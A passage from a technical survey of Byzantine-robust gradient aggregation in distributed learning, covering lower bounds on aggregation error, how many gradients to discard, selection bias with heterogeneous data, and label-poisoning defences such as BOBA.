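Here δ̂ is 1 minus the average of the previous weights, and pᵢ is a Gaussian density with standard deviation s, evaluated at the distance ‖gᵢ − R‖. The estimated Byzantine share δ̂ is computed from the received vectors, so nobody has to choose f̂ and the server doesn't have to delete a set number of vectors. If the honest vectors are all about equally far from R, which happens when a large model has evenly spread noise, they get nearly equal weights and the output is close to the plain mean. An attacker's vector at the same distance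 from R gets the same weight.

The paper's pseudocode starts every weight at 1, which makes δ̂ zero, so the update returns weights of 1 again. The server therefore has to start them slightly below 1. The weights depend on the scale of the vectors. With δ̂ = 0.2, a worker three standard deviations from R gets a weight of 0.02 if s is 1, but 0.15 if s is 0.1.

Karakulev and colleagues tested the method with 20 workers, of which 4, 8 or a varying number up to 9 were malicious, and report that it consistently achieved state-of-the-art performance. The attacks were random updates, reversed signs, false labels and hidden triggers in the training images. They did not test the hidden attack of Baruch and colleagues. Their "i.i.d." setting, meant to represent workers with identically distributed data, used a Dirichlet parameter of 1, which other authors call moderate heterogeneity.

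### A small trusted dataset

If half or more of the workers are Byzantine, no calculation on their gradients alone can be reliable. A server that holds some trusted data can compute its own gradient g₀ as a reference. But a gradient computed from a few samples is very noisy in a large model. With 50 trusted samples, 10,000 parameters and single-sample noise of standard deviation s in every coordinate, the typical error of g₀ is s√(10,000/50), or about 14s.

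Liu, Huang and colleagues, in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, reduce this error by using g₀ in only a few directions. The server first deletes very long gradients, then filters the rest by their position along the directions of greatest variance. It stops when fewer than p directions have a variance above a threshold. Attackers may still hide in those directions, so the server uses the trusted gradient there and the workers' gradients everywhere else:

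R = P g₀ + (I − P) ḡ,

where ḡ is the mean of the survivors and P projects a vector onto the p directions of greatest variance. With p = 5, the trusted samples contribute an error of only s√(5/50), or about 0.32s.

The proof shows that the error doesn't grow with d and matches the best possible rate up to a constant, even when most workers are Byzantine. However, it requires p to exceed 8 divided by the honest share, and the number of workers to grow in proportion to d. The experiments by Liu and colleagues didn't fully meet either condition. They trained a network with about 25,000 parameters on MNIST using 500 workers, 20 percent of them honest, and set p = 5, where the theorem requires more than 40.

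The method still worked well in experiments. In simulated regressions with 80 percent Byzantine workers, it did about as well as two earlier trusted-data methods when the model had 20 parameters, and clearly better when it had 100. On MNIST with 20 percent Byzantine workers, it was only slightly better. The attacks were simple (random vectors and reversed signs). The comparison left out the median and the trimmed mean because they use no trusted data, so it does not show whether trusted data would improve accuracy when attackers are a minority.

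A server may have no trusted data, particularly in federated learning, where the data stay with the workers. Lee and colleagues raise this objection to filters that need clean samples to set a threshold. Liu and colleagues reply that it is usually not hard to collect a small clean set from a reliable source that the attacker does not inspect, and their experiments used only 50 samples.

This reply addresses the availability of trusted samples better than their representativeness. The theory assumes that the trusted samples and all the workers' samples come from one distribution. If they do not, g₀ has a systematic offset that more trusted samples cannot remove. Using g₀ in only p directions keeps most of this offset out of the update, but the workers disagree most in those directions. When honest workers hold different data, some of that disagreement reflects real differences in their data,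 and the server replaces it with an estimate from its own small dataset.

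## How many gradients to discard

Most of the rules described so far need a value for f̂, which the server has to choose without knowing f. Shi and colleagues note that for most rules even the robustness coefficient κ depends on the Byzantine share, which the server has to know in advance. The geometric median and the coordinate-wise median don't need f̂, although with 16 workers the coordinate-wise median equals the trimmed mean at its highest setting, f̂ = 7.

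### A lower bound on the error

A rule that can tolerate f̂ attackers must sometimes ignore f̂ honest workers. Suppose n − f̂ workers send 0 and the other f̂ send 1. If the workers that sent 1 are all Byzantine, the honest workers agree exactly, so their spread is zero and the robustness inequality allows no error. The rule must therefore return 0, even when the workers that sent 1 are honest.

Now suppose that the workers that sent 1 are honest, and that f of the workers that sent 0 are Byzantine, where f is at most f̂. The server receives the same numbers and still returns 0. But the n − f honest values now consist of f̂ ones and n − f − f̂ zeros, so

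honest average = f̂/(n − f), and

honest spread = f̂(n − f − f̂)/(n − f)².

The squared error is f̂²/(n − f)². Dividing it by the spread gives

κ ≥ f̂/(n − f − f̂).

Chen, Zhang and Huang prove this bound, which reduces to the earlier lower bound of f/(n − 2f) when f̂ = f. It applies to every rule with an (f̂, κ)-robustness guarantee, whether the rule deletes gradients or only limits their influence. The table gives the bound for 16 workers.

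| f̂ | Lowest possible κ, no attackers | Lowest possible κ, four attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | no guarantee |
| 2 | 0.14 | no guarantee |
| 3 | 0.23 | no guarantee |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.78 | 1.40 |

Attackers raise the bound by imitating the majority. In the example with f̂ = 4, four of the 16 workers send 1 and the other 12 send 0. If all 16 are honest, the honest average is 0.25. If four of the workers that sent 0 are Byzantine, it is 0.33, which is further from the rule's output.

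An earlier definition of robustness, from Karimireddy and colleagues, requires the error to be proportional to the Byzantine share δ, so a rule must return the exact average when δ is zero. The bound implies that no rule with a fixed f̂ above zero can do this for the actual share and also keep its (f̂, κ) guarantee. Allouah and colleagues note that in a closely related definition, δ is an upper limit on the Byzantine share. Under that reading, the server recovers the exact average only if it assumes there are no attackers.

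A rule built for f̂ attackers keeps its guarantee if f̂ is an overestimate. Chen and colleagues prove this by considering every subgroup of n − f̂ honest workers. The rule's output is close to the mean of each subgroup, and the average of those means is the honest average. A rule built for seven attackers therefore has the same κ when there are four or none, although a rule built for fewer attackers could have had a smaller κ.

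### The worst case when nobody attacks

Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, study the case in which every worker is honest. They prove that the worst-case aggregation error then grows with the number of attackers a rule can tolerate. The bound is f̂/(n − f̂), as in the first column of the table above. (Chen and colleagues misprint it once as f̂/(n − 2f̂), but their table and their general formula both give f̂/(n − f̂).)

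Some rules reach this bound exactly. Take any n − f̂ of the n gradients, and let a be the distance between their mean and the mean of all n. The other f̂ gradients must balance them, so their mean lies at distance (n − f̂)a/f̂ on the opposite side. The spread of all the gradients is then at least

((n − f̂)/n) · a² + (f̂/n) · ((n − f̂)a/f̂)² = a²(n − f̂)/f̂,

and a² is therefore at most f̂/(n − f̂) times the spread. The argument does not depend on which gradients the server deletes. Minimum-diameter averaging, FABA and Multi-Krum with m = n − f̂ all stay within the limit when nobody attacks, as would a rule that deleted f̂ gradients at random.

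The trimmed mean discards twice as many values but has the same worst case. In each coordinate, its output lies between the mean of the n − f̂ smallest values and the mean of the n − f̂ largest. Both means are within the limit, so the output is too.

Without attackers, the geometric median has a κ of at most 1, as Chen and colleagues report from Yang and colleagues' analysis. This is because its distance from the mean is at most the gradients' average distance from the geometric median. Since the geometric median minimizes average distance, that average is at most the gradients' average distance from the mean, which is at most the root of their average squared distance from the mean.

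Krum is much less sensitive to f̂. Chen and colleagues bound its κ by 6n/(n − f̂) when there is no attack. With 16 workers, this bound rises only from 6.4 to 10.7 as f̂ goes from 1 to 7. Krum discards 15 of the 16 gradients for every value of f̂.

These limits describe the worst case, in which the f̂ discarded gradients all differ from the rest in the same way. If a server instead discards f̂ gradients at random, its expected squared error is smaller than the limit by a factor of n − 1. With 16 workers and f̂ = 7, this is 0.05 times the spread instead of 0.78. For symmetric noise, the trimmed mean has an even smaller error, as its efficiency figures showed.

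### From one round to a whole training run

An error that recurs in every round can keep the model away from the optimum. Suppose 16 honest workers train a single parameter w. Twelve have the loss cw², and the other four have the loss c(w + 1)², so the average loss is lowest at w = −0.25. The twelve workers always send the same gradient, 2cw, so a rule that tolerates four attackers must return it. If training converges, the model therefore ends at w = 0, whatever the learning rate. The gradient of the average loss there is 0.5c, and its square is 0.25c². The variance of the workers' gradients is G² = 0.75c², so the squared gradient at the end of training is a third of G², which equals f̂/(n − f̂) for n = 16 and f̂ = 4.

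Chen and colleagues use the same construction with f attackers that behave like honest workers. With a constant learning rate, either the model never moves, or the average squared gradient after a long run is at least

f̂G²/(n − f − f̂),

and the excess loss is at least this amount divided by 2μ. Here μ is the constant in the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which guarantees that the loss is nearly minimal wherever the gradient is small. Yang and colleagues had already proved lower bounds of this kind for training without attackers. Since these results assume exact gradients, G² is the only source of disagreement, and the bounds are zero if all workers hold the same data.

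For the trimmed mean without attackers, the bound on the squared gradient cannot be improved. When the workers send exact gradients, the inequality derived earlier limits the average squared gradient to 2Δ/(γT) + ‖B‖². The first term approaches zero as T grows, and the second is at most κG², which here equals f̂G²/(n − f̂).

The theory is less precise when there are attackers. Chen and colleagues prove an upper limit of 90κG² for workers that take several local steps per round. They also describe a rule that averages each gradient with its nearest neighbours before applying Krum. Its κ is at most 84 times the lowest possible value. Together, these two factors mean the upper limit can be up to 7,560 times the lower limit. Chen and colleagues call the limits tight because both grow in the same way with f̂, but the limits are little help in predicting how much accuracy a particular model would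 lose.

### Accuracy at eight settings

Chen and colleagues measured that loss on CIFAR-10. They divided the 50,000 training images equally among 16 workers and trained ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, with the trimmed mean. They varied f̂ from 0 (the plain mean) to 7. They ran the experiment with no Byzantine workers and with four, each uploading random Gaussian noise. A smaller α again means more unequal data. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

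| f̂ | Values kept per coordinate | No attackers, α = 0.1 | No attackers, α = 1 | No attackers, α = 10 | Four attackers, α = 0.1 | Four attackers, α = 1 | Four attackers, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 65.61 | 78.76 | 80.24 | 10.01 | 10.11 | 10.01 |
| 1 | 14 | 62.28 | 77.31 | 79.45 | 12.85 | 10.04 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 12 | 53.01 | 77.13 | 79.63 | 9.17 | 10.00 | 9.85 |
| 3 | 10 | 51.87 | 76.76 | 78.28 | 11.46 | 23.98 | 25.70 |
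| 4 | 8 | 48.47 | 76.80 | 77.93 | 54.58 | 74.19 | 75.80 |
| 5 | 6 | 47.25 | 76.93 | 77.67 | 49.83 | 73.53 | 75.77 |
| 6 | 4 | 45.27 | 75.32 | 77.91 | 47.65 | 72.62 | 74.35 |
| 7 | 2 | 43.38 | 75.01 | 77.87 | 43.69 | 72.45 | 74.02 |

At f̂ = 7, the server discards 14 of the 16 values in every coordinate. Without attackers, raising f̂ from 0 to 7 lowered accuracy by 22 points at α = 0.1 but by only 2.4 points at α = 10.

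Accuracy generally fell as f̂ increased, as the theory predicts, but the shape of the decline does not match the theory. At α = 0.1, more than half of the total accuracy loss occurred by f̂ = 2, where the lower bound on κ is only 18 percent of its value at f̂ = 7. The bound rises fastest at high f̂, where measured accuracy fell slowly. Some of the smaller differences, such as the slight rise in accuracy between f̂ = 1 and f̂ = 2 at α = 10, are probably due to chance, since Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs.

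More surprisingly, at α = 0.1 and f̂ = 4, the model did better with four attackers (54.58 percent) than with none (48.47 percent). The lower bound on κ is higher with four attackers (0.50) than with none (0.33), which would suggest the opposite result. This is probably because noise values are nearly always extreme, so four of the eight values deleted in each coordinate came from attackers. The server then kept 8 of 12 honest values, compared with 8 of 16 when all workers were honest.

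The attack also helps to explain the results at f̂ = 3, where accuracy was between 11 and 26 percent, compared with 10 percent for random guessing. If the attackers' values are always more extreme than the honest ones, the server deletes all four false values unless all four are on the same side. With random signs, this happens in 2 out of 16 cases, so in an eighth of the coordinates one false value survives among the ten that the server averages. Because the noise is new in each round, nearly every parameter receives such a value within a few dozen rounds. At least one false value survives in five eighths of the coordinates at f̂ = 2, and in every coordinate at f̂ = 1.

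The experiment tests only the trimmed mean, against a crude attack. Attackers who all chose the same sign would defeat f̂ = 3 in every coordinate, and attackers who stayed inside the honest range would also do damage at f̂ = 4 and above. The figures for four attackers therefore show how much accuracy is lost when f̂ is set too high and the attack is easy to detect. The figures without attackers do not depend on the attack, but other rules could lose more or less accuracy than the trimmed mean.

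### Underestimating and overestimating

Underestimating f̂ can produce an error of any size. If n − f honest workers send 0 and f attackers send U, the trimmed mean with f̂ below f returns

U(f − f̂)/(n − 2f̂).

With 16 workers, four attackers and f̂ = 3, this is U/10, and the attackers can make U as large as they like. Chen and colleagues extend the example to a training run in which the attackers send larger values each round, so that the model moves away from the optimum without limit. An underestimate is less serious if the attackers stay inside the honest range. In the earlier Gaussian example, the hidden attack shifted the plain mean, which has f̂ = 0, less than it shifted any of the robust rules. But an attacker who knows that f̂ is too low has no reason to stay inside that range.

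Overestimating f̂ costs accuracy gradually, and the table makes it possible to compare the two risks. At α = 10, setting f̂ = 4 costs 2.3 points if nobody attacks, whereas leaving it at 0 costs 65.8 points if four workers do. A server that cares only about average accuracy should therefore choose f̂ = 4 if the probability of such an attack is above

2.3/(2.3 + 65.8) = 3.4 percent.

At α = 0.1, the corresponding accuracy losses are 17.1 and 44.6 points, and the threshold rises to 28 percent. Both thresholds apply only if nobody notices the failed run. If someone can detect the failure and restart training with a higher f̂, the underestimate does less harm and the thresholds rise.

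The harm from overestimating the number of attackers also depends on how much data each worker holds. *Distributed Byzantine Tolerant Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Era of Big Data* (2019) tests a different algorithm with 600 training samples per worker and random attacks. Performance fell quickly once the number of attackers exceeded the estimate. With fewer than 25 attackers, an estimate of 25 worked better than an estimate of 45. According to the paper, a high estimate does little harm when workers hold many samples, because the server can do without some honest information, but an accurate estimate can be essential when they hold few.

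*Phocas* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion for the trimmed mean, since its upper bound on the expected squared error falls as the server deletes fewer values. Chen and colleagues recommend keeping the overestimate as small as possible and say that f̂ = f gives the best performance. This holds in the worst case, but a higher f̂ can sometimes reduce the error. In the earlier Gaussian example, where a fifth of the workers sent extremely low values, deleting a fifth of the values at each end left a shift of 0.42 standard deviations. Deleting 30 percent at each end would reduce it to 0.35, because the additional deletions remove low honest values whose high counterparts were already gone. With many workers, the added noise is negligible. The worst case is different because it depends on a minority of honest workers that the server ignores altogether.

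### Estimating f during training

A server could avoid the choice by estimating f from the gradients it receives, but it would need some assumption or information beyond a single round of gradients. If twelve workers send 0 and four send 1, for example, the server receives the same messages whether those four are honest or Byzantine.

Karakulev and colleagues' Bayesian method assumes that honest vectors have a Gaussian distribution around their mean. Applied to these 16 numbers with initial weights of 0.9, it reduces the weights of the four ones to zero within a few iterations. As it does so, the spread of the remaining values shrinks, which makes the ones even less likely under the model. The method ends with an estimated Byzantine share of 25 percent and an output of 0. If all the workers are honest, it has overestimated f by four and has the same error as a rule with f̂ = 4. A method that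 estimates f can thus lose as much honest information as one with a fixed setting, although it may do better when the honest gradients have no separate minority.

Knowledge of the noise level can replace knowledge of f. The method in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) finds a gradient in the middle of the group and averages all the gradients within a distance 𝒯 of it. The threshold 𝒯 is proportional to v/√N, where v limits the noise of a single sample and N is the number of samples each worker uses. With m workers, of which a share δ is Byzantine, the error is, with probability close to 1, at most a quantity of the form

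2v√(log(2/p)/(mN)) + 4δ𝒯,

where p is a small number that controls the probability of failure. The first term is the ordinary sampling error of all the workers' data, apart from the logarithm. The second is proportional to the actual Byzantine share, so it disappears when everyone is honest. The server never has to choose f̂.

This does not contradict the lower bound on κ, because the error limit here depends on v and not on how much the honest gradients differ. In the example with 16 numbers, a server with 𝒯 above 1 keeps all of them and returns 0.25, which is exact if every worker is honest. If the four ones are Byzantine, the output is wrong by 0.25. An (f̂, κ)-robust rule with f̂ = 4 would have to return 0 in that case, because the honest workers agree perfectly. The method also needs a reliable value for v. If v is too low, the server discards honest gradients, and if it is too high,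 attackers can cause a larger error.

Trusted data offer another way to distinguish the two cases. In *ByGARS* (2020), the server uses a small dataset from the same distribution as the training data to give each worker a reputation score, and weights the gradients by these scores. The scores can be negative, so if a worker reverses the sign of its gradient, a negative weight can make the gradient useful again. The method is designed for any number of attackers, including a majority.

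*Bant* (2025) instead calculates trust scores from a trial function that approximates the true loss. The noise term in its convergence bound is proportional to σ² divided by the number of honest workers, as if the server had averaged only their gradients. The paper describes this result as almost optimal, but the bound also contains terms that do not shrink with more rounds, including one for the difference between the trial function and the true loss. The server does not have to estimate f, but the model's accuracy depends on how well the trial function represents the honest workers' data.

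A server with a trusted test set could also try several values of f̂ and compare the resulting accuracy. This would have worked well against the noise attack on CIFAR-10, where accuracy at α = 1 rose from 24 percent at f̂ = 3 to 74 percent at f̂ = 4. But attackers can behave honestly during the trial. The server would then see the results for f = 0, where the plain mean gives the highest accuracy. It would switch to the plain mean and have no protection when the attack began.

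## When honest workers hold different data

In the CIFAR-10 experiment with 16 honest workers, heavy trimming reduced accuracy far more when the workers held very different images than when they held similar ones. An honest worker with unusual data sends an unusual gradient in every round, so the server may repeatedly discard that worker's gradients. The model then never learns from that worker's data.

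### Ten workers and one rare class

Suppose ten honest workers train a model to recognise handwritten digits. Two of them hold only images of 9, and the other eight hold only images of other digits. One parameter raises or lowers the model's score for 9 by the same amount on every image. If the model gives 9 a probability of u, the slope of the usual classification loss with respect to this parameter is u − 1 for an image of a 9 and u for any other image, so the two workers with 9s send u − 1 and the other eight send u.

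The honest average is u − 0.2, which reaches zero at u = 0.2. This is the correct value if all workers hold the same number of images. But if the server sets f̂ = 2, Krum, Multi-Krum with m = 8, minimum-diameter averaging, FABA, the trimmed mean and the median all return u. Because u is positive, the server lowers the score for 9 in every round until u is close to zero. The squared error is 0.04 and the spread of the honest values is 0.16. Their ratio is exactly f̂/(n − f̂), the lower bound on κ without attackers.

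The same happens to parameters that respond to particular strokes. None of the surviving workers has an image of a 9, so none of their gradients train the model to recognise one. The trained model misses every 9, and its accuracy cannot exceed 80 percent. A smaller f̂ does less harm. With f̂ = 1, FABA returns u − 0.11 and the trimmed mean returns u − 0.125, so the model still learns about 9s but gives them too little weight.

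Deleting a worker's gradients also makes later deletion more likely. As the model fits the images of the workers whose gradients are kept, those gradients shrink. The other two workers' gradients stay large because the model keeps misclassifying their images.

Bao and He (2022) call this effect selection bias. In *BOBA*, they measured it with 100 honest workers that each held data from only a few classes. There were no attackers, but the server set f̂ = 16. Besides accuracy, they recorded recall, the share of a class's images that the model classifies correctly. The table shows the largest drop in any class's recall compared with the plain mean, in percentage points.

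| Rule | MNIST accuracy | MNIST, largest recall drop | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10, largest recall drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 90.7% | – | 70.2% | – |
| Geometric median | 90.2% | 6.1 | 69.9% | 4.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 89.3% | 20.1 | 69.7% | 9.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 76.7% | 72.3 | 29.8% | 79.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 64.7% | 75.4 | 19.7% | 81.4 |
| Krum | 42.4% | 93.9 | 32.6% | 80.8 |

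Overall accuracy can hide a large loss on one class. Multi-Krum reduced overall accuracy on MNIST by only 1.4 points, but recall for one of the ten digits fell by 20 points. The geometric median did best because it gives every gradient a positive weight.

The trimmed mean probably does so badly because each class can supply the outlying values in the parameters for its own score. Suppose each of ten workers holds examples of a different digit and f̂ = 1. In the parameters for the score of the digit 9, the worker with the 9s sends the outlying values, and the trimmed mean deletes them. The same happens to the other nine digits in their own parameters, whereas a rule that deletes one whole gradient loses only one digit's contribution.

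### Why more samples do not help

Larger mini-batches reduce the noise in each worker's gradient but leave the differences between workers' data unchanged. Bao and He call the error from this noise the inner deviation and the error from the data differences the outer deviation.

In the digit example, the gap between the two groups is 1 however many images each worker uses. In practice u varies from image to image, which adds noise to each worker's value. If this noise is as large as the gap, the server will sometimes keep a worker with 9s by chance. With 100 times as many images per worker, the noise falls to a tenth of the gap, and the server almost always deletes both workers with 9s. So although larger batches reduce the bias from skewed noise, they can increase the bias when workers hold different data.

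### Disagreement that grows with the gradient

The constant bound G² fails when workers' losses have different curvatures, even in simple regression. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with one parameter θ and two honest workers. Each worker has one data point (a, b) and the loss ½(θa − b)². The first worker's point is (1, 0), so its gradient is θ, and the second's is (0, 1), so its gradient is always zero. The spread of the two gradients is θ²/4, which has no upper limit.

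They therefore use the looser bound from the first section, G² + B²‖∇L(θ)‖², and call the condition (G, B)-dissimilarity. In the example, the true gradient is θ/2 and its square, θ²/4, equals the disagreement, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B = 1. G² limits the disagreement where the true gradient is zero, and B² limits how fast the disagreement can grow with the squared norm of the true gradient.

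The second term lowers the share of attackers that any method can tolerate. With exact gradients and an (f, κ)-robust rule, a step is certain to reduce the loss only if the squared gradient is larger than κG² + κB²‖∇L‖², which is impossible if κB² is 1 or more. Even with the lowest possible κ, f/(n − 2f), the condition κB² < 1 requires

f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

The right side is the breakdown point, which equals 1/2 when B = 0, 1/3 when B² = 1, and 1/5 when B² = 3.

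A simplified version of their construction shows why no algorithm can do better. It has 20 workers, four of them Byzantine, and a single parameter θ. Four workers send the gradient of ½(θ − z)², another four send the gradient of ½θ², and the remaining twelve send zero because their losses do not depend on θ. If the second group of four is Byzantine, the best value of θ is z. If the first group is Byzantine, the best value is 0. The server receives the same messages in both cases, and the possible error is unbounded because z can be arbitrarily large. In both cases the honest workers satisfy the condition with G = 0 and B² = 3, which puts the breakdown point at exactly 4/20.

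The construction also gives a simple meaning to the breakdown point. Suppose that h honest workers have data that determine θ, with the same curvature and the same optimum, and that the other honest workers send zero. Then B² = (n − f − h)/h, and the condition f/n < 1/(2 + B²) reduces to f < h, which means that the honest workers with data on θ must outnumber the attackers. With four such workers, four attackers and twelve honest workers that send zero, the condition fails, because the twelve zeros don't help the server distinguish the four honest workers from the four attackers.

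Which group is larger also depends on whether the server counts workers or data. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), a paper on training across hospitals, notes that if a robust rule weights workers by sample size to preserve no-attack accuracy, its breakdown point becomes a share of the data instead of a number of workers. A hospital with more than half the data could then outweigh all the others combined. When a large hospital turns Byzantine, the paper separates the harm done by its attack from the unavoidable loss of its honest data. It pairs each attacked run with a control run in which that hospital does not train. The control shows the accuracy lost because the data is missing, and any further drop in the attacked run is damage from the attack.

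Below the breakdown point, some error still remains. For strongly convex losses with curvature of at least μ, Allouah and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee an excess loss below

(1/(8μ)) · f / (n − (2 + B²)f) · G².

With 20 workers, four of them attackers, the fraction multiplying G² is 0.33 at B² = 0, 0.5 at B² = 1 and 1 at B² = 2, and it grows without limit as B² approaches 3. Robust gradient descent could match this up to a constant factor if its aggregation rule had the lowest possible κ, but existing rules have larger values. Multi-Krum's κ is at least 1.33 here, so its guarantee requires B² to be below 0.75.

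Training may also slow down. The number of rounds in their guarantee grows in proportion to 1/(1 − κB²), which is 3 when κ = 1/3 and B² = 2. They observed slower training in a regression experiment but leave open whether every robust method must be slower.

B is hard to determine for a real model. If every worker's loss is convex, B² = 2L_max/μ − 1 is provably large enough, where L_max is the sharpest curvature of any worker's loss and μ measures the weakest curvature of the average loss. If L_max/μ is 10, then B² is 19 and the breakdown point is 1/21, or less than 5 percent. This formula can be pessimistic. In the example with two workers, it gives B² = 3, although 1 is enough.

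An experiment on MNIST suggests that the lower breakdown point matters in practice. Ten honest workers each held images of a single digit, and one to nine Byzantine workers sent reversed gradients. The trimmed mean, Krum, the median and the geometric median, each combined with nearest-neighbour mixing, all failed once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine. These rules may fail before the theoretical limit, so the result does not show that B² was 2, the value that a breakdown point of a quarter would imply.

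### False labels and the plain mean

These limits assume that attackers can send anything, but many real attackers may control only their data. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a secure email system in which hackers mark spam as ordinary mail. Their software still follows the protocol for computing and sending gradients, but the labels it uses are false.

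In the digit example, any labelling of a worker's images produces a value between u − 1 and u, so one worker with false labels can change the plain mean by at most 0.1. Deleting the two honest workers with 9s changed the output by 0.2.

To generalise this, Peng and colleagues use two limits. At every θ, each honest worker's expected gradient lies within ξ of the true gradient, and each poisoned worker's lies within A of it. If a share δ of the workers is poisoned, then apart from sampling noise

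plain mean − honest average = δ · (poisoned average − honest average),

so the plain mean is off by at most δA. For a robust rule, let ρ be a number such that the output is never further from the honest average than ρ times the distance of the furthest honest gradient. It is then off by at most ρξ. With momentum, which makes the effect of sampling noise vanish over a long run, the average squared gradient is at most a constant times

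- δ²A² for the plain mean,
- ρ²ξ² for the robust rule.

Both bounds have the same constant, so the plain mean's bound is lower if A/ξ < ρ/δ. No rule can have ρ below δ/(1 − 2δ) when δ is at most a third. With one poisoned worker in ten, the plain mean's bound is therefore lower than any robust rule's if A is less than 1.25ξ. For the trimmed mean, the proven ρ is 1.125 with nine honest workers, so the two bounds would be equal at A = 11.25ξ. The trimmed mean may become more accurate than the plain mean at a smaller A, because its actual error can be smaller than its bound.

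Unequal data increase ξ, which makes A < 1.25ξ easier to satisfy. Peng and colleagues prove that for softmax regression (a standard linear classifier), A and ξ are of the same order when each honest worker holds one class that no other honest worker has and the workers' images have similar brightness. In their experiments, ξ is also close to A in this case, both for the linear classifier and for small neural networks.

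They also prove a lower bound of δ² · min(A², ξ²)/8 on the error of any method whose result does not depend on which workers are poisoned. When A is at most ξ, the plain mean therefore has the best possible error up to a constant factor. Their comparison of rules is less conclusive. For small δ, they list the trimmed mean and FABA with an error of order δ²ξ², the same as the plain mean, and centred clipping with a larger error of order δξ². The entry for the trimmed mean leaves out a factor from their proof that can be as large as the number of honest workers.

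In the main experiment, ten workers trained a small network on MNIST, and one of them replaced the label b with 9 − b on some or all of its images. When no labels are flipped, all ten workers are honest. The table shows test accuracy in percent. LFighter is a defence that groups similar gradients and discards the smaller, denser group. A smaller α again means more unequal data.

| α | Labels flipped by one worker | Plain mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
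|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 94.4 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| 5 | all | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| 0.1 | none | 94.1 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| 0.1 | all | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| 0.03 | none | 94.3 | 93.0 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| 0.03 | all | 83.1 | 81.5 | 74.4 | 94.0 | 75.1 |
| 0.01 | none | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
| 0.01 | 60% | 93.6 | 90.4 | 86.0 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
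| 0.01 | all | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

At α = 0.01, the plain mean was the most accurate at every level of label flipping. With no flipped labels, the trimmed mean scored 14.5 points lower than the plain mean, and FABA scored 7.8 points lower. FABA's loss is about what we would expect if the server discarded the gradient of one worker that held most of the examples of one digit.

The plain mean loses its advantage when data are less unequal and the attack is strong. With every label flipped, FABA and LFighter beat it by 11 points at α = 0.1, and LFighter still beat it at α = 0.03. When all workers drew from the same distribution, the plain mean was clearly worst for softmax regression. The experiments therefore support using the plain mean against false labels only when data are very unequal or poisoning is mild.

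FABA's results at α = 0.05 show especially clearly how deleting honest workers lowers accuracy. Its accuracy was 89.8 percent without false labels and about 86 percent when the poisoned worker flipped 20 to 60 percent of its labels, but it rose to 93.9 percent when that worker flipped 80 percent. The likely reason is that the server deletes the worker whose gradient is furthest from the mean, which was an honest worker under weak poisoning and the poisoned worker under strong poisoning.

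### The case for worst-case protection

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) conclude in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* that the usual threat model is "not an overkill" for poisoned data. They find that the best robust methods give optimal protection whether attackers poison some or all of a worker's data. Their proof covers losses that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition and attacks that aim only to make the model worse in general.

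Peng and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the size of the disturbance, since the other result lets poisoned workers have an unlimited effect. Whether false data can have such an effect depends on the loss. For the regression loss ½(θa − b)², the gradient is (θa − b)a, so replacing a label of 1 with a million can make the gradient about a million times as long. In image classification, where an attacker can choose only among ten labels, no label has this effect. Both optimality results can therefore be correct.

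Bao and He's experiments show that the plain mean's accuracy depends on limiting the attacker. They added 15 Byzantine workers to the 100 honest ones and tried several attacks. Under Baruch and colleagues' hidden attack, which uses false gradients close to the honest ones, the plain mean reached 65.4 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 63.7 for Multi-Krum, 42.0 for the geometric median and 29.7 for the trimmed mean. When the attackers instead sent the honest average multiplied by −20, the plain mean fell to 10 percent, the level of random guessing, while Multi-Krum reached 54.8 percent.

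Multi-Krum scored 1.7 points below the plain mean under the first attack and about 45 points above it under the second. Trusting the plain mean makes sense only if something outside the aggregation rule prevents huge gradients. Even an honest worker can send one because of a software fault. The server can limit gradient size by clipping, but clipping honest gradients may add its own bias.

### Projecting onto the honest subspace

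Bao and He's method, BOBA, uses the way label differences shape the gradients. Suppose all images of a class come from the same distribution whichever worker holds them, and only the mix of classes varies. A worker's expected gradient is then a weighted average of the class gradients,

E[gᵢ] = Σ pᵢ꜀ Γ꜀,

where pᵢ꜀ is the share of class c in the worker's data and Γ꜀ is the expected gradient for that class alone. With three classes, all expected honest gradients lie in a triangle with the class gradients at its corners. With ten, they lie in a nine-dimensional version of the triangle, however many parameters the model has. A worker that holds only 9s is at a corner, far from the centre but still inside the permitted shape.

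The server needs a few labelled images of each class to estimate the corners. It then proceeds in two stages:

1. It fits a flat subspace through its own class gradients, finds the n − f̂ workers' gradients closest to it, refits the subspace to those, and repeats until the fit settles. It then projects every gradient onto the subspace, which removes any part of a false gradient that points elsewhere.
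2. It calculates which mix of classes would produce each projected gradient. A false gradient may require a strongly negative share of some class, which no real dataset can have. The server rejects workers with a share below −0.5 and averages the rest. If this would leave fewer than n − f̂ workers, it keeps the n − f̂ with the least negative shares.

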